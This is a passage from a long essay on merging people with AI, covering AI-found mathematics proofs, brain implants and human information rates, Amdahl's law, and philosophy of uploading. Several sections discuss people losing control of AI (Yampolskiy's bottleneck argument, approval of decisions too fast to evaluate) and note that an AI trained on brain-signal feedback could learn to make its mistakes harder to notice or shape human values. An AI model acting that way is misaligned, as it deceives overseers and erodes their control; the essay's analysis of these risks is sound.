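Mathematics could turn out to be one of them, at least for finding proofs. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) remembers language models as toys in 2024 and as useful only "sometimes" in early autumn 2025. The entry for early 2026 is "holy god". This is one person's impression, and dynomight also insisted in October that people were not yet obsolete in mathematics.

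### Wanting to understand the answer

Mathematicians usually want to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct, whereas a win in chess counts even if nobody understands the moves. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a 2024 workshop at Harvard where a group of participants agreed that they didn't care whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem, as long as they could read the proof. When the writer asked whether that included the Riemann hypothesis, the writer thought the mood became slightly less friendly.

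They got an answer without a proof they could read. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to get less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining and refining it. Tao especially values finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

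People have plenty of this work to do, but they may not do it better than AI. Sernau's team needed Claude to shorten the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein is using three AIs to explain it. But an AI can't understand the proof for a person. If people are to understand mathematics, some of them have to spend time learning it, however good the AI's explanations become.

That slows the team down. dynomight estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive, even though it can often do in minutes what used to take them hours. If the AI did its share instantly, a 50% gain would mean that it did one-third of the work and dynomight did the other two-thirds at the old speed. Faster proofs would barely change the 50% gain. dynomight expects that people could go much faster while still following the mathematics, but only up to a limit. They briefly consider removing their own "tiny organic brain" from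 the process.

### Conferences and hiring committees change their tests

Until 2026, a good paper was reasonable evidence that its authors understood the subject, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, no longer assumes this. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), it writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

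Despite the limit of five, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. A video is also a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote and nobody can interrupt with a question.

An interview is harder to fake. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty for hiring committees. Committees would consider any work a candidate produced before July 2026 but no more than three works from then on, and would test how well the candidate understands them. A long list of recent papers would no longer help, much as a long run of draws no longer separates correspondence chess players. Older papers would still count as evidence, which favours people who had time to write some before AI could write them.

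STOC and the hiring proposal let people use AI and then examine what they have learned, whereas over-the-board chess bans it. Their approach seems better suited to a field that wants results as well as skilled people. But someone who can explain an AI's proof perfectly may have had no part in finding it. Alpöge might have struggled with detailed questions about the Riemann proof, since by his own account he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics when he announced it.

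### Choosing what to prove

Unlike chess, mathematics has no fixed goal. Anyone can write down a true statement that nobody has proved, but most such statements are worthless. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) complains that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and wants them to ask what they want to make happen. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who published the essay on his blog, describes its theme as a "final stronghold" in which people decide which mathematics is interesting and worth doing.

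People still lead in choosing problems, partly because of skill and partly because of authority. Spotting which problems will lead somewhere is a skill, and an AI that has read the whole literature might come to do it better than people. But mathematicians have the authority to decide what they want to know, because they are the ones who want it. An AI could predict their choice, but they would still be entitled to make another one. A patient has similar authority to decide whether to have an operation, even without knowing any medicine.

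Mathematicians can have that authority without the means to use it. The most difficult results of 2026 came from unreleased models inside two companies, and Alpöge could take his childhood problem to one of those companies because he worked there. A university professor can decide that a question deserves an answer, but may have to wait until one of the companies agrees.

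## Brain implants: what a direct link to AI would change

Alpöge typed to Claude and read its replies on a screen, as most people who work with an AI do. A brain-computer interface would make the link more direct, and it is the only step beyond an ordinary human-AI team that people have begun to try. More than 30 people have taken part in trials of the implant made by Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016. Musk hopes such implants will one day let people keep up with AI. Whether they could depends on what slows people down, which might be the link to the machine or human thinking itself.

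### From an intention to a moving cursor

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, was paralysed from the neck down in an accident at a lake in 2016, and for eight years he worked a computer with a stick held in his mouth. *The Merge*, by Ashlee Vance in LIFE magazine, describes his operation on 28 January 2024. A surgeon in Phoenix removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The threads carry electrodes and run to a coin-sized device, which sends their signals to a computer by radio. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023).

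Neurons signal one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode close to a neuron can detect. Arbaugh's motor cortex still produces spikes when he tries to move his hand, even though the command never reaches the muscles.

Software has to learn what the spikes mean. In a typical calibration session, the user watches a cursor and imagines moving it while the software records how often spikes occur at each electrode. Some neurons fire faster when the user intends a movement to the right, others when the user intends one upwards. The simplest decoder gives each electrode a weight and adds up the results:

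speed to the right = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the number of spikes a second above the electrode's resting level, and w is how strongly activity there predicts a movement to the right. Suppose one electrode has a weight of 0.3 and records 10 extra spikes a second, and another has a weight of −0.1 and records 5 extra spikes a second. The cursor then moves right at 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 centimetres a second. A second sum gives the vertical speed. Many newer decoders use a neural network instead of a weighted sum. With either method, the user sees where the cursor goes and corrects it, as with an unfamiliar mouse.

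Decoding speech is harder. The software estimates which sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then works out the most likely words. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites one system that reached 62 words a minute, about half the speed of an advanced typist, and another that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute.

A speech implant can detect words the user doesn't mean to say. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the brain's language areas are also active when someone reads silently, imagines a conversation or holds back a remark. The implant must therefore let the user choose and confirm what to say, and confirming takes time. A decoder that skipped this step would be faster, but it would send out some words the user didn't intend to say.

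Arbaugh's implant reads the movements he intends. To ask a chatbot a question, he moves a cursor to type it, then reads the answer with his eyes, so he and the chatbot are still separate. Vance's statement that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" goes well beyond this. The implant has changed Arbaugh's life by letting him use a computer again, which most people can already do.

### What a device can write to the brain

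Writing to the brain means stimulating neurons, usually with small pulses of current, and it is much cruder than reading from the brain. *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (Kozai, 2026) compares it to putting a charge on the wires in the walls of an office building. Lights flicker and speakers crackle on every floor, so everyone inside can tell that somebody has sent a message but not what it says.

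When researchers stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch in the hand, people report buzzing from one electrode, tapping from another and a cool feeling from a third. More current makes the feeling stronger but no more natural. In the visual areas, each electrode produces a spot of light or darkness, and the spots don't combine into a picture. Electrodes in the eye have done no better. According to Zheng and Meister, despite decades of work, every patient who received a retinal implant remained legally blind, and the main companies went out of business while patients still had the implants in their eyes.

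A crude signal can still be useful. Jiang cites an experiment in which stimulation that produced a sense of touch helped people control a robotic arm. In closed-loop stimulation, a device monitors the brain and sends pulses only when it detects a particular pattern, such as the start of an epileptic seizure. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Miao, 2026) reviews its use against epilepsy, severe depression, chronic pain and movement disorders, and describes its use to enhance healthy people as exploratory. These treatments shift the brain from one state to another, but a direct link from an AI would have to put facts or arguments into it, which they don't do.

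Even a perfect device might not be able to install a skill. Jiang gives the example of playing the piano. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying it into someone else's brain would not make that person a pianist. Stimulation might make practice more effective, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

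### The field at the end of 2026

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company runs to support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The implant remains experimental (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Neuralink's announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the trial.

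Engineers measure a pointing device's performance in bits a second. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one target out of eight takes three bits. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits a second on its own cursor test, though many of his threads had slipped out of place in the weeks after surgery. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, people managed between 4.8 and 6.4 bits a second with an ordinary mouse and less than 0.5 with Brainfingers, which needs no surgery. The two tests differ, so Arbaugh's score doesn't prove that he is faster than a mouse user. But it suggests that a good implant can bring a paralysed person to about the level that a healthy person can already reach with a mouse.

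Researchers do not yet have enough evidence to call the implants safe over the long term. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that studies are small and sometimes include the same patients, that long-term follow-up is incomplete, and that researchers have little data from removed devices. An easily overlooked harm in the review is that a person may come to depend on an implant and then lose it when it fails.

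Companies are looking for ways to avoid pushing wires into the brain, because every wire displaces some tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes one alternative. Technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the surface of the cortex, where the neurons would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record the activity of the added cells, and light would stimulate them. The patent is not evidence that the method works.

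Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, has said it wants to connect to neurons with molecules and carry the signals by means such as ultrasound. Subsense, which Ray Kurzweil joined in September 2026, is working on nanoparticles that would reach the brain without surgery. Either approach would matter more for merging than adding a few thousand more electrodes to an implant, because few healthy people will have brain surgery to do something they can already do with a mouse. But both companies still have to show they can match the precision of an electrode next to a neuron.

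### Musk's case for a faster link

In 2018 remarks that Zheng and Meister quote, Musk said the long-term purpose of Neuralink was a high-bandwidth interface that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". Bandwidth is the amount of information a link can carry each second. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. "It's just too slow."

The argument for a direct link has two steps. First, people think much faster than they can type or speak, so a faster link would let them express more of their thinking. Second, expressing more would let them take part in what AI does instead of being left behind. The first step feels obviously true to most people, since anyone who has struggled to put an idea into words has felt that there was more in their head than they could say.

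Zheng and Meister think this feeling is an illusion. They compiled nearly a century of measurements of how fast people process information when they act, perceive or remember, and found a rate of about 10 bits a second.

They count only differences that change the outcome. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second, and a word averages five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

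2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it doesn't count. Typists also rely on the text's predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to type random letters.

Musk could reply that slow fingers are exactly his complaint, so tasks that depend less on the hands are better evidence. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so knowing which one it is takes 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, Tommy Cherry spent about 5.5 seconds looking, or 11.8 bits a second. He needed about as long to memorize the cube as to turn it. If his hands had been holding back a much faster mind, looking should have taken a small fraction of the time that turning did.

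| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorizing a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognizing objects, for half a second | 30–50 |

On this evidence, Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and they suggest that he use a telephone instead of an implant.

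A faster link into the brain looks even less useful, because people already have a fast one. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, and the light-sensitive cells that feed it take in over a billion. The brain discards nearly all of this before the person makes a decision. An AI can already give someone more information than they can use by putting it on a screen.

### Whether the limit is the channel or the brain

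The figure of 10 bits a second is only a rough average. The table runs from 5 to about 50, and the figure for speech is three times as high as the one for listening, probably because researchers made different allowances for how predictable language is. If the true limit is 40 bits a second, as a supporter of implants could argue, a typist uses only a quarter of their capacity, but they could use most of the rest by talking, without an operation.

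Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, objects that the estimate leaves out what people do without thinking. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, a competitor of Neuralink, calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that if 14 groups of joints each have ten possible positions and are sampled ten times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second.

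That is a good reason for a paralysed person to want a fast link to a robotic arm, but the link would offer little to somebody who wants to keep up with an AI at mathematics, because the extra bits concern joints such as elbows and knees. Angle accepts this, although he heads an implant company. He writes that if only the speed of tasks mattered, present implants would already be good enough for people to abandon their bodies and run robots through a chat window. He wants faster links because people also care about the experience. A sighted person, for example, would not swap their sight for a voice describing the room.

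Angle and Jiang also explain why a slow mind can need a fast recording. Angle compares it to a speed camera, which has to take a detailed photograph of a number plate to read just a few characters. Similarly, it may take a thousand electrodes to recover 10 bits a second reliably. The number of electrodes is therefore a guide to the quality of the recording rather than to how much information the mind produces.

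Jiang raises the objection that could still support Musk's view. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that never leaves the brain. Only better implants are likely to show whether one exists. Jiang doubts that it is very fast, because the brain evolved to control a body and works at the body's pace. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution, while their rhythms have hardly changed.

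Research on attention supports the same conclusion. People can follow only one conversation at a party, although their ears pick up all of them. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, though examining many lines at once would be an enormous advantage. A cable from a grandmaster's brain to a chess engine would still carry only one line of thought at a time. Scientific American concludes that if Musk built his interface, he would probably be disappointed.

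Images may be a partial exception. Vikash Gilja, an engineer quoted by Genetic Literacy Project, thinks Musk imagines sending a mental picture straight to another person's brain, and that extra bandwidth would help there even if it did nothing for speech. An architect who could put an imagined building on a screen would save a lot of drawing. How much depends on how detailed mental pictures are, and they may well be vaguer than they feel. Similarly, people believe they see their whole surroundings sharply, but they see detail only near the centre of their gaze.

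The channel clearly limits what a paralysed person can do, and implants can remove much of that limit. When a healthy person makes deliberate choices, the evidence suggests that the limit is the brain. A better link might make that person a few times faster, which would be welcome but far less than Musk needs.

The number of bits also doesn't measure their value. Picking one problem from a list of a hundred takes less than seven bits, and Alpöge's decision to work on the Riemann hypothesis may have been more valuable than anything else he told Claude. If the most valuable things people tell an AI are this short, a keyboard is fast enough to send them.

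### A calculator in the head

Scott Alexander's claim that a calculator in the head is little better than one in the hand fits these figures fairly well. To multiply two eight-digit numbers, a person has to enter 16 digits at about 3.3 bits each. That is 53 bits, which takes about five seconds at 10 bits a second, whether the person thinks the digits or types them. Both devices then do the calculation in no noticeable time, so the implant saves only the time it takes to find the calculator.

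An implant that saved nine seconds on each question would save half an hour a day for someone who asked 200 questions. People would also ask questions they now don't bother with, as they did once they could look things up without going to a library. So Alexander somewhat understates how useful the device would be, and "little better" is plainly wrong for Arbaugh, who couldn't hold a calculator.

A device that saves its owner half an hour a day doesn't help them understand multiplication any better. To change how a person reasons, it would have to supply answers before the person knew to ask for them, in a form that other parts of the brain could use like a memory. Nothing researchers can write to the brain today comes close. A device that did this would be what Alexander calls a real merge, and it would involve rewiring the brain.

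### The slowest part of the team

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that joining a person to an AI won't keep people in control of advanced AI in the long run, even if the link is perfect. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he grants that such a cyborg may help at first, while the AI's abilities are narrow. But AI improves and the human brain doesn't, so the human part becomes "nothing but a bottleneck". He expects the combined system to eventually remove the person from control, either openly or by leaving them in place with nothing to decide. He makes the same point in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). In June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon similarly asked what a "meat brain" would do amid much faster hardware.

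A formula from computer design shows how severe the bottleneck is. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers, pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If a person does a share p of the work at the old speed, and AI makes the rest k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and the person does 10 of them. If an AI does the other 90 hours of work 1,000 times faster, that part takes about five and a half minutes. The whole project then takes 10.09 hours, which is only 9.9 times faster, and the AI is idle for over 99% of that time. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the project only 10 times faster.

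An implant could help by speeding up the person's own part. The table shows the effect of doubling the person's speed while AI does everything else 1,000 times faster.

| Person's share of the original work | Speed-up without an implant | Speed-up with an implant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 91 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 667 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When a person does a tenth of the work, doubling their speed nearly doubles the overall speed. But cutting their share from 10% to 1% increases it about ninefold and requires no surgery, so any competing company will be tempted to give the person less to do. Yampolskiy's implicit removal would probably happen this way. No one would have to decide to exclude people, because companies would notice on project after project that work goes faster when people have less to approve.

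Amdahl's law only covers speed, but Yampolskiy's argument also depends on his claim that the person would have nothing of value to offer a superintelligence. A slow partner can be worth waiting for, as when a surgeon waits for a patient's consent. The chess and medical examples support Yampolskiy where the AI and the person are doing the same job, such as finding the best move or naming the disease, but they don't show that an AI doesn't need people to tell it what they want.

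A person can communicate a choice quickly. Choosing one option out of a million takes 20 bits, or about two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits per second. Judging whether the choice is a good one takes longer. If an AI made 1,000 important decisions an hour and a person had to approve each of them, they would have 3.6 seconds per decision, in which they could handle about 36 bits. That is enough to answer yes or no, but not to read the question, so the person would be formally approving decisions they couldn't evaluate. An implant that doubled their speed would raise the limit to only 72 bits per decision.

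### Adding to the brain

If the brain is the limit, one option is to enlarge it. Kitamura (2025) argues in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* that adding to a brain scales better than replacing parts of it, because only replacement parts have to fit in the skull. The additions could be electronics or organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells.

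Supporters of implants can take less comfort from the paper than this suggests, because its own model has electronic additions falling behind. Kitamura assumes that a decision is really the user's only if the user's brain does the thinking that settles it. Let Φ be the capacity of the brain and F the flow of information between the brain and the machine. The amount of genuine deciding the person can do is then

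I = g(Φ, F), where F cannot exceed Φ

The function *g* rises with both quantities. But the brain has to handle everything that flows through the link, so *I* can never exceed *g*(Φ, Φ), however powerful the machine is. This is the bottleneck argument again, made here by an author who wants augmentation to work. Once AI passes *g*(Φ, Φ), people with only electronic additions either fall behind or let the machine decide for them.

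Kitamura's solution is to raise Φ by adding organoids, alone or together with electronics. It depends mainly on the model's assumption that there is no upper limit on how much tissue a person can add. The model also assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially. If it doubled each year, after ten years a person would need about 1,000 times their starting capacity to keep up. An adult brain weighs around 1.4 kilograms, so if capacity grew in proportion to weight, they would need about 1.4 tonnes of living tissue. Combining the tissue with electronics reduces this amount only by moving work to the electronics, which, according to the same model, can't make the decisions.

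Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how fast each technology improves and that larger organoids pose a greater risk to the user's identity. Nobody has yet combined organoids and electronics in a human brain to make a person more intelligent. The paper is useful mainly because it separates how much the combined system can do from how much of it the person can decide, which Musk treats as one question.

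### Brain signals as a way to guide AI

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is to abandon the goal of keeping pace with AI. In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto for brain-computer interfaces published in October 2026, Saturnin Pugnet starts from the same "bandwidth problem" as Musk but is more concerned with who directs AI than with how much people produce. He contrasts two ways to align AI with people, or make it pursue what they want. Alignment-by-control restrains the machine from outside, while alignment-by-integration connects human values and intentions to it directly. He thinks control may work for a few years but that "only integration will last".

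He thinks interfaces would help in three ways. The brain could serve as a blueprint for a well-behaved AI. Brain recordings could become training data, so that an AI learned what people value from their brains as well as their writing. And a wider link would let people direct AI better. The 10-bit limit constrains the third use but not the second, because an AI could learn from millions of people beforehand and wouldn't have to wait for any of them while it worked.

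*Mind-reading tech aims to make AI actually intelligent* (Uko, 2026) describes an early version of the idea, a system that detects the reaction "that's not what I meant" in a person's brainwaves. An AI could use this signal to recognize that it had misunderstood an instruction and try again before the person said anything. The signal is useful even over a slow channel, because a single bit at the right moment can prevent minutes of wasted work.

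Feedback from brain signals works only when the person can tell that something is wrong. A user who asks a robot for a cup and sees it pick up a plate will react at once. By the end of the Riemann proof, the material was beyond Alpöge's expertise, so he might not have reacted to a serious mistake. Brain signals show what a person thinks of an AI's work, which is of little use if the person doesn't understand it. An AI trained to avoid triggering these reactions could also learn to make its mistakes harder to notice.

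Jiang's point about confirmation also applies here. People often feel a flash of annoyance or desire before they have made a judgement, and then decide not to act on it. Someone who wants to stop smoking still craves cigarettes, and an AI that learned from their brain activity might conclude that it should provide them. Speech and votes convey less than brain activity does, and more slowly, but people have had a chance to think before they speak or vote.

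Integration might also let the AI shape human values. A link that lets human values shape the AI would make this possible once it could write to the brain as well as read from it, and the AI would have more opportunities to do so because it is faster. Writing to the brain is far too crude at present for this to be an immediate danger, but the link Pugnet wants in the long run, which would widen "the mind itself", would have to do it much better. His proposal requires the AI to be trustworthy before people connect to it, so integration can't replace the other work on alignment.

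Pugnet says people have only a short time to set the terms of their integration with AI. He calls this period the "Phase Lock Window" and says that once it closes, people will have no say. AI is improving month by month, while Neuralink took eight years from its founding to its first patient and almost three more to reach a pivotal trial. That trial will test whether the implant is safe and useful for people with ALS, and Neuralink has not said when the trial will end.

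## Replacing the brain part by part: would the person survive?

If the brain is the slowest part of a merged mind, a faster link to a computer won't help much. Ray Kurzweil proposes moving most of the thinking out of the brain, which no current implant attempts. In a talk covered in MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he predicted that in the 2030s molecule-sized robots will enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to the cloud. By 2045, he said, people will have fully merged with AI, and their intelligence will "expand a millionfold".

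At that point the artificial part would do almost all the thinking. Kurzweil doesn't see this as a loss, because he counts the artificial part as the person. A Nautilus review of his latest book quotes him saying that once AIs are part of us, "it is we who will be doing those things".

Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the merge in 2045, according to Orf (2026) in *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article. On that timetable, people would have to live through 16 years with human-level AI before they could fully merge with it.

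The technology is at a very early stage. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the method planned by Subsense, the company Kurzweil now advises. Users would inhale charged nanoparticles, and a cap containing magnetic coils would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice, and has shown visitors a cap that doesn't work yet. Even a working cap would only be another way to link the brain to a computer.

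### Swapping neurons one at a time

The philosopher David Chalmers examined a more thorough version of the idea in *The Singularity* (2010), which lists four possible fates for people in a world of machines far more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means having little or no contact with the machines, which he compares to a country shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority means sharing a world with them as lesser beings. He doubts this would work, because the machines would be enormously faster, and he thinks it would make human lives less significant.

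That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. They could enhance their brains, or copy them into computers and enhance the copies. Chalmers thinks people would probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" to match the machines' speed and capacity in the long run.

He describes several ways to do it. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and build a working model in software. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain alive, but it needs a scanner far more precise than any in prospect when he wrote. In gradual uploading, a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron and learns how the neuron responds to its inputs. The device then takes the neuron's place and moves on to other neurons until all have been replaced.

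Chalmers argues that consciousness would survive this process if each device did exactly what the neuron it replaced had done. The person would then behave normally throughout and keep reporting the same experiences. If the final, wholly artificial brain were not conscious, consciousness would have either vanished at one step or faded over many.

If consciousness vanished at one step, a single neuron, or part of one, would make the difference between a full mental life and none, which he finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, there would be people with half their experience gone, perhaps seeing in black and white, who sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. He finds that hard to believe too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely stay.

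However, people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual parts of the brain insist that they can still see. This doesn't refute Chalmers, because his imagined patients would function perfectly, but it makes it easier to believe that experience could fade without the person noticing.

The patients couldn't settle the matter by telling their doctors how they felt, either. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, describe a "chip test", in which surgeons replace a piece of brain tissue with a chip and watch for signs that the patient has lost some part of conscious experience. This could expose a bad chip, but a chip that copied the neurons' outputs perfectly would produce the same reports whether or not the patient had lost the experience. Chalmers predicts that people will accept gradual uploading once their friends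 have done it. He is probably right, but for the same reason, their acceptance wouldn't show that the friends had survived.

He makes a similar argument about identity. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. After the first month, Dave is surely still the same person, and the same is true from each month to the next. If so, Dave is still the same person at the end, when he has no biological brain left.

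Anyone who disagrees must say which 1% replacement killed Dave, or else hold that he died gradually. Small changes can add up, as when someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time. No single removal seems to stop it being a heap, yet eventually no heap remains. Chalmers replies that the brain also replaces its own matter over the years, so if gradual replacement kills Dave, this natural process may be killing everyone.

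That is a good reply as long as the new parts work exactly like the old ones, but then Dave ends up no more intelligent than before. His new brain might run 1,000 times faster and fit nearly three years of thinking into a day, but to become superintelligent he would also have to think differently. His parts would then no longer be exact substitutes, so the argument about consciousness wouldn't apply to him. Chalmers thinks a person could survive gradual enhancement too, provided that each stage is psychologically close to the one before. This view is reasonable, but he gives much less argument for it.

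### Schneider's case that a merge could kill

Susan Schneider's *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) explains her warning about enhancement. It begins with essential properties, which a thing must keep to go on existing. People can't know whether they would survive a merger until they know which of their properties are essential.

Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive. If a person is essentially a brain and body, replacing the brain ends the person. If the self is an illusion, there was never anyone to survive, though someone who believes this might still want to merge with AI to add more intelligence to the universe. Supporters of merging usually prefer the theory that a person is essentially an arrangement of memories, abilities and ways of thinking. Silicon might be able to carry the same arrangement.

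Kurzweil holds a version of this theory that Schneider calls patternism. He points out that the body constantly replaces its molecules, and writes, "I am rather like the pattern that water makes in a stream." The water changes every moment, but the pattern can last for years. Patternists think the mind is a program that the brain runs, so they believe the person survives wherever that program runs.

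Schneider tests this with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner expecting to wake up in his new body, but when a doctor tells him he can get out, he realizes he is still in the old one. The android has his memories and takes over his legal identity and possessions, while Sullivan goes to spend the rest of his life in a colony on the moon.

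At the moment of the scan, both have Jake's pattern, so patternism implies that both are Jake. But they are two people, and only one of them has a tumour, so having Jake's pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake. Philosophers call this the duplication, or reduplication, problem.

A patternist could also require that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who climbs out of the scanner has done so since birth, whereas the android's path starts in a different place. The man is therefore Jake, which is the right answer, but this also means the company sold him a replacement rather than a longer life. Schneider concludes that a patternist who accepts this requirement must admit that uploading can result in death.

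Destroying the original brain during the scan doesn't obviously make the upload the same person. Chalmers imagines a nondestructive upload of Dave, which leaves both the original, BioDave, and the upload, DigiDave. He asks why DigiDave should become Dave just because BioDave is gone. One answer is that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only when BioDave is absent. That makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which many people find hard to accept. Another answer is that Dave splits in a nondestructive upload and survives as both.

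Philosophers are divided on whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed them and built an exact copy elsewhere. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 38% thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies.

Schneider's argument works well against scanning and copying, but less well against gradual replacement. Dave has no duplicate, and his brain stays in his skull, following one continuous path through space. Chalmers would hesitate before a destructive upload for reasons much like hers, but says he would happily choose a gradual one over living on in an increasingly slow biological body. Schneider's worry about gradual change is instead that enough enhancements could turn someone into another person. The duplication problem doesn't support that claim, although it would apply to Dave if the company replacing his neurons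 kept a backup.

Turner and Schneider imagine a shop in 2045 that sells a package called "Merge", which transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about personal identity, much as drug companies disclose medical risks. For now, they advise people to avoid enhancements that replace brain tissue and to prefer biological ones. That advice is sensible for customers who can wait, but nobody expects biological enhancements to make people a million times more intelligent.

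### Parfit's reply

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought people worry too much about whether the survivor would be them. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, he imagines using a machine that copies him to Mars but leaves him on Earth with a failing heart. By video, the copy promises to love his wife, look after his children and finish his book. Parfit admits this consoles him only a little. But he argues that being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival, because nearly everything worth caring about continues.

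The relation that Parfit called R carries on. Uzquiano's *What Matters in Survival* defines it as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. A person has this relation to a future self who, because of how the person was before, has their memories, carries out their intentions and keeps much of their character.

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit supports this with a series of imaginary operations. In each one, surgeons replace some share of his cells with exact duplicates, all at once. If they replace none, he wakes up as himself. If they replace all of them, many people would say that a copy wakes up, but the same people don't know what to say at 30, 50 or 70%. It is hard to believe that at some point a few extra cells turn him into somebody else. No experiment could find such a point, because the patient would always wake up believing he was Parfit.

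Parfit thought the question "Will it be me?" could have no answer in such cases, unless people have souls or something similar, and he saw no good evidence that they do. Someone who knew exactly which cells the surgeons had replaced and which memories remained would know everything there was to know, and whether to call the result the same person would be only a choice of words.

Parfit found this liberating. *Remembering Derek Parfit*, in the London Review of Books, quotes him describing his earlier life as a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind about identity, the walls disappeared, and he felt closer to other people and less concerned about the rest of his own life. Many readers who accept his reasoning would still not step into the machine.

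His reply is most useful for mergers in which the survivor closely resembles the original. A second series of operations suggests what could happen in other cases. The new cells differ slightly from the ones they replace, so each operation makes the patient a little less like Parfit, until the surgeons produce a copy of Greta Garbo. R weakens along the way, and by the end nothing that mattered to Parfit is left. A millionfold enhancement could resemble this series more than the first. The survivor might remember Dave's childhood perfectly but keep almost nothing else of him.

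### Down to one part in a million

A merge that replaces the brain could kill the person and leave behind a machine with their memories. One that adds to the brain could instead leave them alive as a tiny part of a system that does its thinking elsewhere.

Suppose surgeons replace a brain's roughly 86 billion neurons with exact substitutes until only 86,000, or one in a million, are left. The person still solves the same problems and makes the same choices, so their contribution and control haven't changed, and only their identity is in doubt. They have survived if people are patterns, but died at some point during the replacement if people are their brains.

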